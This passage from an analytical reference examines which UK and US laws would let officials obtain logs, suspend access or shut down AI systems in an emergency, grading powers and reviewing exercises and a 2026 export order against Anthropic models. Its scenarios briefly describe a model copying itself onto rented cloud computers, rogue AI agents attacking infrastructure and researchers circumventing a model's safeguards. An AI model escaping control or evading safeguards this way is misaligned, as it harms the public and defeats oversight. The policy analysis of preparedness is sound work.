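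A minister may make new regulations when the old ones expire, but the three conditions apply again. An urgent need would be hard to show in February if the agent had been inactive since December, so an investigation lasting several months would probably need ordinary legislation.

| | Hour 6: obtain logs | Hour 12: suspend access | Hour 24: isolate data centre | Hour 48: keep restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
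| Ordinary law | 2018 Regulations; may not cover the developer | 2018 Regulations; only after a security failure | Nothing suitable in the 2018 Regulations | A new Act |
| Emergency law | Section 22, general words | Section 22: orders and prohibitions | Section 22: orders and confiscation | Sections 26 and 27 |
| Trigger | Emergency, necessity and urgency (sections 19 and 21) | Same | Same | Same, met afresh at each renewal |
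| Office holder | King in Council or a senior minister | Same, or someone the regulations name | Same as hour 12 | King in Council or a senior minister, then both Houses |
| Reach | Doubtful in the US | British users; developer doubtful | Good, if the regulations name the South East | United Kingdom |
| Speed | Probably too slow | Possible if drafting starts at once | Fast once regulations exist | Approval within 7 days of laying; 30-day limit |
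| Safeguards | Minister's declaration, proportionality, human rights law | Same | Same, with other tenants to consider | Votes in both Houses |
| Remedy for disobedience | Small penalties, hard to enforce abroad | Penalties for British users | Physical entry, if the regulations allow it | As before, until the regulations lapse |
| Gap | Target out of reach; too slow; scope contested | Target out of reach; missing information | Missing information | No lasting power, by design |
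| If it is a false alarm | Company discloses confidential data for nothing | Other customers lose a working service | Owner may receive no compensation | Restrictions may continue until Parliament acts |

The trace covers only two bodies of law in detail. A real study would have to check surveillance law, health service law and the contracts between the companies before reporting that officials could do nothing.

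If the weekend fell during the Christmas recess, the timetable for approval would barely change, because section 28 would require Parliament to return within five days, counting the day the minister made the regulations. The largest gap in the table would disappear, however, if the developer had its servers, staff and assets in Britain.

### What the cyber bill would change

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would fill some of the gaps, but it is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the Lords are due to return to the bill on 7 December, the Monday in the example.

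The bill would require a first report within 24 hours of an organisation becoming aware of an incident, and a fuller one within 72 hours. It would apply to data centre operators and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and it would cover some incidents that have not yet disrupted any service. These changes are useful, but the first report could lawfully arrive as late as hour 24, so no one can rely on having it at hour 6. MPs also debated an amendment that would have required organisations to report whether an incident involved a previously unseen kind of failure in a machine learning system. The minister replied that the bill was technology-neutral, and the amendment's sponsor withdrew it (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

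A more important change for the weekend is a power for the Secretary of State to give directions. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describe its use in "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". This condition would be easy to meet if a hostile state had hijacked the agent, but harder if the cause were an accidental fault in hospital software, and on Saturday afternoon nobody knows which has happened.

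The government is also trying to extend its powers to AI companies abroad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new clause from October that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government plans further consultation and secondary legislation, so it could not use the power as soon as the bill passed. The inspection power would also not let the government shut anything down. Proposals for a shutdown power, such as MP Alex Sobel's amendment on "last-resort" measures, are not law either.

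### Why ministers did not use Part 2 for Covid-19

The journalist Paul Mason points out in *When war comes home* that no government has used the Act's emergency powers since Parliament passed it in 2004. The government did not use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic, which seems an obvious case.

Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 did not apply because the government had known about the problem early enough to pass other legislation. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week. Ministers also used an existing law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, to make England's first lockdown regulations. It is hard to argue that emergency regulations are necessary if an existing law is sufficient.

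Critics suspected that ministers wanted to avoid the closer scrutiny in the 2004 Act. Under the 1984 Act's urgent procedure, the lockdown regulations could run for 28 days before both Houses had to approve them, and longer if Parliament was away. Part 2 of the 2004 Act would have required approval within seven days of the regulations being laid before Parliament, and would have let the Houses amend them.

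The wording of the Act gives Rees-Mogg's argument only limited support. Section 21 requires the need for new provision to be urgent, and a need can be urgent even when everyone saw the emergency coming. The existence of the 1984 Act is a better reason, but it doesn't rule out the critics' explanation, since ministers could have had a suitable law and also welcomed the reduced scrutiny.

Unlike in the pandemic, ministers in the AI example have no week in which to pass a bill and no equivalent of the 1984 Act to use. Covid-19 is therefore weak evidence that they would be unable to use Part 2 for an AI emergency. It is better evidence that they may be reluctant to, which could delay the response by hours. Because no one has used Part 2, no court has ruled on emergency regulations made under it, and civil servants have no precedent to copy. The Cabinet Office is preparing a review of the whole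 Civil Contingencies Act for 2027.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's finding

The Centre's September 2025 report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, found that the government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre modelled its framework on Britain's approach to biological security. Its four objectives are to anticipate threats, prevent them, prepare for incidents, and respond. The report considers the disruption of critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors, and takes from Covid-19 the lesson that governments should prepare for unlikely events with severe effects. As the firm describes it, the report is closer to listing the functions a government should perform than to tracing one emergency through the statutes.

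The report makes 34 proposals for the government's long-delayed AI bill. In an emergency, officials would be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The government would hold regular exercises with the leading developers and publish a national AI security strategy.

The Centre doesn't expect Britain to regulate the models themselves. Its director of AI policy, Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". This makes the proposals more attractive to a government that doesn't want to upset Washington or drive away investment. But it also makes Britain more reliant on emergency powers, because it will have done less beforehand to prevent an emergency.

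The fictional weekend supports the finding in part. Ordinary law would give officials no reliable way to get the logs or suspend access, but once ministers had made regulations under Part 2, they could do almost anything to a data centre in Berkshire. Shaffer Shane's comments to TIME are more careful than the headline finding. He said that relying on legislation that is 20 or 50 years old is "not necessarily going to be the best approach", and worried that ministers would pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". That worry is justified for an emergency order to a company in California, but much less so for an order to isolate the data centre.

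The distinction matters for choosing between the proposals. A new British power to demand information would be as hard to enforce abroad as the old one, unless a developer that refused could lose something it values, such as permission to sell to British hospitals. A duty to report incidents would help officials find out sooner what is happening. Exercises might speed up the response more than either, because they would show whether anyone can draft emergency regulations at a weekend. A power designed for AI could still be better than Part 2. It could have a lower trigger and apply before patients are in danger. It could also be narrower, so that ministers would not have to use one of the broadest powers in British law to obtain logs.

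### Does the method always recommend more power?

Civil liberties lawyers have good reason to distrust this kind of exercise. The analyst writes a scenario in which the danger is real and government intervention would help, then looks for places where the law would obstruct that intervention. A recommendation for new powers is therefore unsurprising, and the same method applied to burglary would probably find that the police need to enter houses more easily.

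The best reply is to record excessive powers and missing safeguards in the table alongside the gaps. The last row does this with a false alarm, in which the agent was harmless and a faulty database update caused the problem. Section 22 allows confiscation, and even destruction, "with or without compensation", so the data centre's owner might get nothing. The Act doesn't require the minister to ask anyone with technical knowledge before acting. The minister must consult the devolved governments about regulations that affect them, but may skip this if the matter is urgent, and failing to consult doesn't make the regulations invalid. Strangely, a government whip could in principle make emergency regulations when the minister for AI could not, because the Act counts the Treasury Commissioners as senior ministers and most of them are whips.

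The row should also record safeguards that work. Under section 30, courts treat emergency regulations as subordinate legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act, so a judge can strike them down. The table lists the 30-day limit as a gap because officials wanted longer, but the limit is also the main protection against ministers using emergency powers for convenience. The analysis should report it as both, since reporting only the gap unwittingly favours the officials' view.

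The AI studies described so far don't appear to record findings of this kind systematically. Wasil and colleagues' procedure, for example, ends with a list of gaps. The Centre's proposals, as Burges Salmon and TIME report them, mostly add powers and duties, although the Centre also wants its national strategy to make the handling of AI risks more accountable. Mason's work on planning for war comes closer. According to the University of Exeter, where he is an honorary fellow, he argues that Britain needs new emergency powers and new wartime institutions, along with democratic oversight.

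In Britain, others usually do this part of the work, and they do it later. The Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers both reported on the cyber bill in July 2026, and Liberty and Privacy International had submitted joint evidence to MPs in February, according to the UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. At a committee sitting that month, the opposition's Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise national security directions even if the government had redacted them, and the minister said yes. Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

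The drawback of this division of labour is that critics see a proposed power only after ministers have decided they need it, when the scenario that justified it may no longer be under discussion. If the original study had included the false alarm, it would have had to address what should happen to the data centre's owner before anyone drafted a clause.

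## Deciding whether a broad old power counts

Section 606(c) of the US Communications Act of 1934 allows a president who has proclaimed a national emergency to close or take over certain devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". Computers emit some, so a lawyer could argue that the President may shut down a data centre. Another could reply that the section only covers devices suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles, a description that servers don't readily fit. An analyst has to decide whether to record the section as a power or record a gap.

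The example comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum on whether the US government could track and license frontier AI under laws it already had. The institute's short answer was no. It still reviewed eleven groups of laws, including some it thought officials were unlikely to use, and rated how likely officials were to use each one. It didn't estimate how any of them would fare in court, because too much would depend on the details.

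In an emergency, officials may only have to stop one model for a weekend, so a statute that could never support a permanent licensing regime might be enough. Four of the laws are worth testing against the scenario in which the unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers.

### Four federal laws

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it for the safety-test reports. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but section 705 remains, so officials could still try to subpoena the escaped model's logs. The company could answer that the Commerce Department has mostly used the section for one-off surveys of defence industries, and that a live incident is different. The department last surveyed AI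 this way in 1994.

Title I of the same Act lets the President put government contracts ahead of private ones and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. During Covid-19, agencies used it to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, and officials could plausibly use it to get cloud computing ahead of other customers. Using it to make a company switch something off would be harder. The institute suggests that the government could in theory order a developer to give priority to other work, but this would be more aggressive than any past use, and nobody has used the allocation power since the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must also find that the material in question is scarce. That would be hard to show for a model that copies itself.

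Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress did not extend them until November (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A few provisions never expire, including one that protects companies from antitrust suits if they make voluntary agreements with the President's approval. During the lapse of about six weeks, the government could therefore have approved an agreement among AI companies to pause together, but it could not have used section 705 to demand their records. The next two expiry dates were in January and September 2026. In August, a draft stopgap law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included the Act among its extensions to 11 December. An analyst working on 5 December would have to check whether the power was due to expire in six days.

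The Commerce Department can act much faster under its export rules. It can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 about chips for China and Russia. The rules even count showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting. But they generally exempt published software, so they are little use against a model whose weights anyone can download. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules on publishing encryption software as unconstitutional restraints on speech. The institute thinks the government may have a better case for restricting weights, because people cannot read them.

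The escaped-model scenario raises the more basic questions of whether there was an export and who made it. If the model copied itself to another company's computers in the United States, nothing would have left the country. If it copied itself to Ireland, lawyers would still have to determine who the exporter was.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies once the President has declared a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A foreign government's theft of model weights would probably meet the requirement for a foreign threat, but a model's escape from a San Francisco laboratory without foreign help might not. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and it is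 unclear whether these include model weights.

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Six of the nine justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, because its long list of powers does not include them and a power to "regulate" imports is not a power to tax them. They treated the other items on the list as real powers over foreign actors and over Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An order blocking a foreign company's account with an American cloud provider therefore looks about as legally sound as it did before the ruling.

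Three of the six justices also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before reading a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance, and they saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so the point about emergencies is not a holding of the Court. A lawyer advising on a first-ever use of IEEPA against an AI developer would still have to take the point seriously.

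The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can also demand confidential information for industry studies without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In past settlements, it has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. These are considerable powers over a company that sells to the public. However, the FTC applies them case by case, usually over months, and an unreleased model has no consumers yet.

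### How the courts narrowed pandemic powers

In September 2020 the CDC banned many evictions, reasoning that people who lose their homes move in with others and spread disease. It relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which authorises regulations necessary to stop communicable diseases spreading between states. Those words seem broad enough to cover this, but the next sentence of the section gives examples such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals.

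In August 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, the Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling against the ban take effect. The majority thought the landlords were virtually certain to win. It read the examples as limiting the general words to measures that act directly on disease, and added that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give CDC so much power over housing.

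The workplace vaccination case went much the same way. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency rule requiring workers at employers with at least 100 staff to be vaccinated, or to wear masks and take a weekly test. The rule covered about 84 million people. In January 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Court blocked it because the agency's statute concerns dangers at work, and people could catch Covid-19 anywhere. The majority indicated that OSHA could still issue narrower rules, such as one for laboratories that handle the virus. On the same day the Court allowed a vaccination requirement for staff at health facilities that took federal Medicare or Medicaid money, since the health secretary had long attached infection-control conditions to those funds.

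An analyst in 2019 could have predicted some of this. For evictions, the analyst would have cited section 361, noted that CDC had never used it on housing, and given its list of examples as the main argument against using it to stop evictions. For workplaces, the analyst would have reported that OSHA had issued nine emergency rules in its history, and that only one of the six challenged in court had survived in full. The analyst should not have concluded in either case that the power was missing, since three justices dissented in each and such a firm conclusion would rely on hindsight. But "CDC can stop evictions" would have been wrong too, and a more cautious entry might have prompted officials to ask Congress for a clear power. Congress was willing to act, at least at first, and passed a limited eviction ban in March 2020.

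This assumes the analyst would have thought of evictions, which is doubtful for anyone working from the British influenza scenario or one like it.

CDC's ban operated for most of a year before the Supreme Court ended it, whereas an appeals court suspended OSHA's rule the day after publication. A measure based on a doubtful power may therefore outlast a weekend-long emergency, but officials cannot count on it.

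### Governors who can suspend the law

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of reporting a gap that an official could close during the emergency. CDC once planned a telephone line, Flu on Call, on which nurses would help callers get antiviral drugs during a severe pandemic. State laws on who may prescribe medicines stood in the way. Sunshine, Thompson and colleagues therefore checked whether governors could set such laws aside in a declared emergency (*An Assessment of State Laws Providing Gubernatorial Authority to Remove Legal Barriers*, 2019). In 35 states, governors could suspend or amend both statutes and regulations. In seven they could change only regulations, and in the other eight they had no express power to change either.

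During the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, New York's governor suspended the rules on who could give vaccinations, and dentists, pharmacists and midwives were soon able to help. Minnesota's governor could suspend regulations but not statutes, so responders had to wait for the legislature. An analyst who read only the two states' vaccination laws would have reported the same gap in both, missing the New York governor's power to close it.

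Suspending a law removes an obstacle but does not usually create a power to give orders. North Carolina is an exception, because its governor may make new law in an emergency. In an AI emergency, a governor could waive the rules on competitive bidding and hire engineers the same day, but could not use a suspension to give a developer orders. Federal law and constitutional rights would still apply. The count describes the law in June 2017, and some states have since restricted their governors. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

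### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government tried one of these old powers on a frontier model. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an overview by the law firm Spencer Fane.

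The firm calls the episode "the Anthropic shutdown", but the letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, but reserved the right to reimpose them.

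The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same.

They could have disagreed just as much about the law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, yet the order applied to all foreign nationals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application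 of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and notice process that goes with this second provision.

Neither provision settles what counts as exporting a model. A foreign national in Ohio who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Commerce's past guidance treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on many of another model's answers. The *Review* finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes compiled software, which people can also reverse engineer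 with enough effort. It thinks IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators took up the question in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to six senior officials. Two of its nine requests were about legal authority. The senators asked which powers the administration would use to restrict AI models, whether these would include export controls on foreigners inside the United States, and how that would fit with existing law. They also asked what authority it had for any model changes it pressed a company to make, formally or informally, by threatening export controls. In June the President had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

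An analyst who asked in May 2026 whether the government could take a released model offline within hours would have found an arguable power to cut off foreigners and no obvious power to cut off Americans. When the order came, Anthropic took the model offline for everyone that evening, because it faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed and could not sort its users by nationality. A company that could sort them would have been free to keep its American customers. The export rules would also have been a poor tool against a model misbehaving inside its developer's own test systems, as OpenAI's did in July, because that kind of misbehavior need not involve any customer.

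Some of this confusion was avoidable. The previous November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a report on federal readiness, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). CNAS found that the administration's AI Action Plan left "open questions around implementation and authorities", and expected voluntary information-sharing by AI companies to become insufficient over time. It recommended regular exercises, contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, and a plan for requiring companies to share information if they stopped doing so voluntarily. A contingency plan for a broken safeguard would at least have given government lawyers a reason to decide what counted as an export before that Friday evening in June.

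### Settled, arguable or absent

A workable rule is to grade each power, and to write beside the grade the best argument against using it.

- A power is **settled** if its wording covers the step and officials have done something similar without losing in court.
- It is **arguable** if a competent lawyer could defend the step, but the use is new or faces a serious objection.
- It is **absent** if no competent lawyer would defend it.

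The analyst should grade a particular use of a statute, because the same statute can earn all three grades.

| Power | Use | Grade | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Stop a chip sale to a named Chinese buyer | Settled | The buyer may use a middleman |
| Export rules | Cut off a model's foreign users | Arguable | Remote use is not an export |
| Export rules | Stop Americans using a model in America | Absent | No foreign person and nothing leaves the country |
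| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Subpoena an escaped model's logs | Arguable | The section is for industry surveys, and it may have expired |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Make a developer stop a model | Arguable | The Act exists to increase production |
| IEEPA | Block a foreign thief's US cloud account | Settled | Officials may not know who the thief is |
| IEEPA | Stop a home-grown model with no foreign link | Absent | The threat does not come from abroad |
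| FTC Act | Halt an unsafe public release | Arguable | The FTC has dealt with fraud and data security, not weapons |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close a data centre | Arguable | A server is not a navigational aid |

Lawyers could reasonably dispute several of these grades. The Institute for Law & AI did not estimate the odds in court, for the good reason that they depend on exactly what the government does. A scenario removes part of that difficulty because it specifies the order, the company and the time. The grades are also coarse, so they don't imply more precision than anyone has.

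The middle label, "arguable", is perhaps too coarse, since it covers both the subpoena, which might well succeed, and the data centre that is supposedly a navigational aid. The written objection lets a reader tell them apart. For an arguable power, the analyst should also note whether the company would probably obey on the night and how soon a court could intervene. The analyst should then record the power in the findings as a gap of contested scope, the seventh kind on the earlier list, even if officials expect it to work.

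A think tank that wants new legislation has a reason to grade existing powers too low, while a department that wants to look prepared has a reason to grade them too high. One precaution is to have two lawyers grade separately and record "arguable" wherever they disagree. Government lawyers may resist the rule's other requirement, writing down the best argument against their own power, because an opponent could use it in court, but outside analysts don't have that reason to leave it out.

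## Testing the reading with the officials who would use the law

A power that every lawyer would grade as settled can still fail in practice if the official who holds it does not know about it or is afraid to use it. An analyst cannot detect either problem by reading statutes, so the next step is to present the scenario to the officials who would have to act and ask what they would do and what authority they think they would have to do it.

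### What officials believe about the law

For *The Role of Law in Public Health Preparedness*, Jacobson, Wasserman and colleagues (2012) conducted 144 interviews with health and emergency officials in nine American states. They compared what the law required, which they called the "objective legal environment", with what practitioners thought it required. Most local professionals relied on their perceptions, which often did not match the law. The main reasons were a lack of legal training and difficulty getting clear and consistent advice.

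Officials can be wrong about which powers they have. One who wrongly believes she lacks a power will wait for permission she doesn't need, and a desk review would miss this because the statute grants the power. Another may plan around a power he doesn't have. A desk review would find that the power is missing, but not that he is relying on it.

Jacobson and colleagues concluded that legal preparedness was seriously deficient, and that better knowledge and quicker legal answers could measurably reduce illness and death. The interviews are good evidence for the first conclusion. The second is plausible, but interviews can't show how many people have been harmed because officials misunderstood a statute. The paper's modest recommendations were to teach officials the existing law, keep a catalogue of answers to key legal questions, and settle disputed points before an emergency.

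European officials had similar trouble. *Pandemic influenza control in Europe* (2010) describes workshops at which participants complained of confusion about who had authority to act. Some national plans included measures with no basis in law. One participant asked how anyone was supposed to make people obey a minister's order to wear masks in public. Another said that the law gave the minister some enforcement powers but that nobody used them.

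### The Social Distancing Law Project

The Social Distancing Law Project combined legal research with a test on officials. Social distancing here means measures such as quarantine, curfews, closing public places and cancelling large gatherings. In 2006, the White House Homeland Security Council published a pandemic influenza plan that gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) nearly 200 tasks. HHS asked CDC to find out whether state law was good enough to support social distancing, and whether officials could legally hand out antiviral drugs on a mass scale. CDC sponsored the project, and the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), whose members are the states' chief health officials, directed it.

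CDC did not have the resources to cover every state, so for the first round, in 2007, it chose 15 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, all of which either hosted one of its quarantine stations or bordered a jurisdiction that did. The stations look for travellers with infectious diseases, and most are in areas where several governments' responsibilities overlap, so legal confusion there could do a lot of harm. In 2009 and 2010, after H1N1 influenza began to spread, nine more states accepted an invitation to take part. The 26 jurisdictions were not a random sample, and states that volunteer for a legal audit may well be better prepared than states that don't.

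Each jurisdiction began with a legal assessment, which lawyers for its own health agency carried out using a standard list of questions from CDC. Association of State and Territorial Health Officials and CDC's *The Social Distancing Law Assessment Template* (2010) contains a revised version for any state or locality to use. It covers restrictions on movement, cooperation between jurisdictions, closing public places, dismissing schools and cancelling mass gatherings. For restrictions on movement, the lawyers have to establish:

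- who may order a restriction, and who may enforce it
- whether the law allows the quarantine of a group or of a whole area
- what the penalties are for disobedience
- what legal protection a restricted person has
- how long the restriction can last, and how officials renew or end it
- whether officials could be liable for ordering it

The lawyers then judge whether the law is sufficient. They consider the measures both with and without a declared emergency, which is useful because officials may need to act before anyone has declared one.

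The second part was a tabletop exercise, called a legal consultation meeting, in which officials talked through their response to an unfolding scenario. Twelve of the first 17 jurisdictions held one, with 25 to 130 people attending, and most meetings took a full day. The guidance suggested inviting judges, police, tribal leaders, the governor's lawyers, hospitals and businesses as well as health officials. CDC wrote an influenza scenario that each state could adapt to its own laws. Afterwards the states wrote up what they had learned and revised their legal assessments where necessary.

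In both rounds, the problems lay more in how officials would use the law than in the law itself. The second-round lawyers concluded that their states had adequate authority for social distancing, although some important questions and gaps remained, such as how state and local laws fitted together. They also wanted agencies to coordinate better, for instance on enforcement and liability. In the first round, some states found ambiguities in their laws, and more found that they needed to clarify who would do what. Participants in Massachusetts were more confident that they had enough legal authority than that their policies and procedures would let them use it. The second-round states planned to educate policymakers, clarify some of their laws and write model emergency ordinances for local governments.

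These findings fit well with the interviews. A state's senior health lawyer may be right that the law is adequate while a county health officer misunderstands what it allows.

The word "adequate" calls for some caution, though. CDC wanted each agency's own lawyers to do the work because they knew the law best, but those lawyers were also judging powers that their employer would have to rely on. An outside lawyer might have been less generous, particularly about powers that no court had considered for decades. Few American jurisdictions had tried community-wide infection control since the mid-1950s.

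The project also suggested sending participants the legal assessment two weeks before the meeting. This is a sensible way to teach officials the law, and it leaves more of the day for discussing coordination. But it makes the meeting a poor test of what they would have known if the emergency had begun that morning.

### Dark Winter, TOPOFF and Crimson Contagion

Two exercises held before the September 2001 attacks showed that officials would disagree about their powers. TOPOFF, in May 2000, included a simulated release of plague in Denver. The governor restricted travel, but the police and the National Guard doubted that they could keep people at home. In Dark Winter, in June 2001, former senior officials played members of the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself and objected that restricting public gatherings was up to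 the states, not Washington.

Crimson Contagion, in August 2019, was much larger. Over four days, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations, among others, responded to an imaginary influenza virus that had spread from China to Chicago. It was a functional exercise, so participants held conference calls, wrote briefings and asked one another for supplies instead of only discussing the scenario.

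The government's plans put HHS in charge, but according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department lacked the powers and money to do the job, and participants were confused about several of the relevant laws. The last column of the table is this reference's own classification.

| Law or directive | What HHS found | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
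| Presidential Policy Directive 44 (2016) | HHS may lead the response but has no way to give other departments tasks or pay them | Missing power |
| Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (2003) | The homeland security secretary coordinates federal operations, which conflicts with the 2016 directive | Two bodies in charge |
| Public Health Service Act | HHS leads on health, with little authority over departments that deal with the wider effects | Missing power |
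| Economy Act of 1932 | HHS may pay other agencies for help, but only for things it could lawfully do or buy itself, and it had no money for this | Power too narrow, no money |
| National Emergencies Act | A declaration relies on powers in other statutes and adds none of its own | No help by itself |
| Defense Production Act | The Act covers pandemics, but players did not know how they could use it to make companies produce supplies | Lack of knowledge |
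| Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law | A pandemic could be an "emergency", but the definition of "major disaster" does not mention one | Contested scope |

Because the two directives conflicted, officials at an online National Security Council meeting during the exercise were unsure whether HHS or the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was in charge, and which would send out tasks. Both agencies then sent briefings to the White House, so it was unclear which was the official version.

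Money was just as serious a problem. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared, and that getting usable funds from Congress could take two months or more. The public health emergency fund that Eric Hargan had called a dry hole more than a decade earlier still had little in it.

Some of the players' doubts turned out not to reflect what the law allowed. HHS considered a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act unlikely, partly because the Act had so rarely been used against a disease. President Trump made one on 13 March 2020, two months after the date on the report. Agencies also used the Defense Production Act that year. For these two laws, a clear legal opinion in 2019 might have been more useful than a new statute. But a legal opinion could not have given HHS the power it lacked to assign tasks to other departments.

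### The AI exercises

RAND's Day After AGI series has taken many people through AI emergencies in two-hour tabletop exercises that require no preparation from players. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the total in the hundreds.

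*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of an exercise in which players act as senior national security officials advising the President. In the first half, a cyberattack on robots, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

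Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. All 11 players in the fourth run had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 in the third. RAND invited officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. That list does not include the Justice Department, whose lawyers would advise on emergency powers, or the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect critical infrastructure.

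In every run, players wanted to shut down the systems that the agents might have infected but doubted that the government could. They were unsure how a targeted shutdown would work and thought it would need the cooperation of the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them abroad. They also noted that the government would depend on network owners for information about what the AI was doing. A lawyer would see these as questions about direction powers and information powers, but the players mostly discussed them in terms of technical capability and partnership, although two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

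Players do not seem to have worked with real statutes. Smith and colleagues do not name any law that players relied on, and they cite only one statute, in a footnote about the official name of the Department of Defense. Players may still have mentioned the law. The notetakers were looking for key issues, capabilities and plans, so they could easily have recorded a remark about legal authority under another heading or left it out.

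Other scenarios in the series raise legal questions too. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then asks for government help because it believes it has built AGI first. Players suggested relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to classified data. Some favoured a more aggressive response, "short-circuiting" the government's normal processes. A legal gap analysis would begin by identifying which of those processes are required by statute and which are customs that the President can change quickly.

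*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest of the three published sets, with ten runs and 119 participants. In its scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The legal answer could be quite different for each, since restricting models means giving orders to a company that may have done nothing wrong.

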